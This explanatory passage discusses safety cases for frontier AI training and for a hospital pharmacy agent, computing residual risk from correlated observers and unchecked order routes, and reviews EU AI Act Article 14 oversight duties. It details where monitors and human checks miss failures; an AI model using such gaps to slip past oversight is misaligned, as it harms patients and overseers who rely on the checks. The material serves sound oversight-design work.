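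*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, meaning training by reward. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that are hard to predict. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, the running of the training and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express, they include live monitoring that misses as little as possible and unalterable records of the agents' actions. The guidelines apply only to training, so they would not cover a hospital's use of the finished model.

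IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes a proposal in which several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The run would also pause by itself if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time. The vetoes follow the rule that either observer may raise the alarm. This rule reduces misses only if the reviewers would notice different things. If they all read the same document and none looks at the records behind it, they are likely to miss whatever its writers missed.

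A safety case for the pharmacy could begin with the orders that nobody checks. If the agent handles 100,000 orders a year and one in 1,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful orders a year. The pharmacist and the checking program both see nine in ten orders. The rest go through by telephone and neither sees them, so about 10 harmful orders get through unchecked. The two observers both miss the same 3.7% of the other 90, which is about 3 more. The residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards, is about 13 harmful orders a year.

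The hospital can use this calculation to decide where to spend its money. Sending the telephone orders through the same checks would prevent nearly ten harmful orders a year, whereas removing all the correlation between the observers would prevent between two and three.

Each number depends on an assumption, and the document should give the evidence for it and what would make it out of date:

| Assumption | Evidence | Reason to measure again |
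|---|---|---|
| One order in 1,000 is harmful | An audit of 20,000 past orders found 20 | The supplier updates the agent |
| Each observer misses 10% | Each missed 30 of 300 planted errors | Real errors start to look different |
| Both miss 3.7% | They missed the same 11 planted errors | The program switches to the agent's own model |
| Nine in ten orders pass both | A count of orders by route | A ward finds a new way to place orders |

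The document should also record who decided that 13 is acceptable and how many of the alarms lead to action in time. A correct alarm about an order that has already reached the patient counts as a miss.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers miss failures, and it sets no limit on that rate. A hospital could therefore have a trained overseer, a clear screen and a stop button and still not know its miss rate.

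Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will confirm 1% of them if their errors are independent and 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Requiring separate confirmation should stop one person from copying the other, but their errors can still be correlated because a blurred photograph is hard for both to judge.
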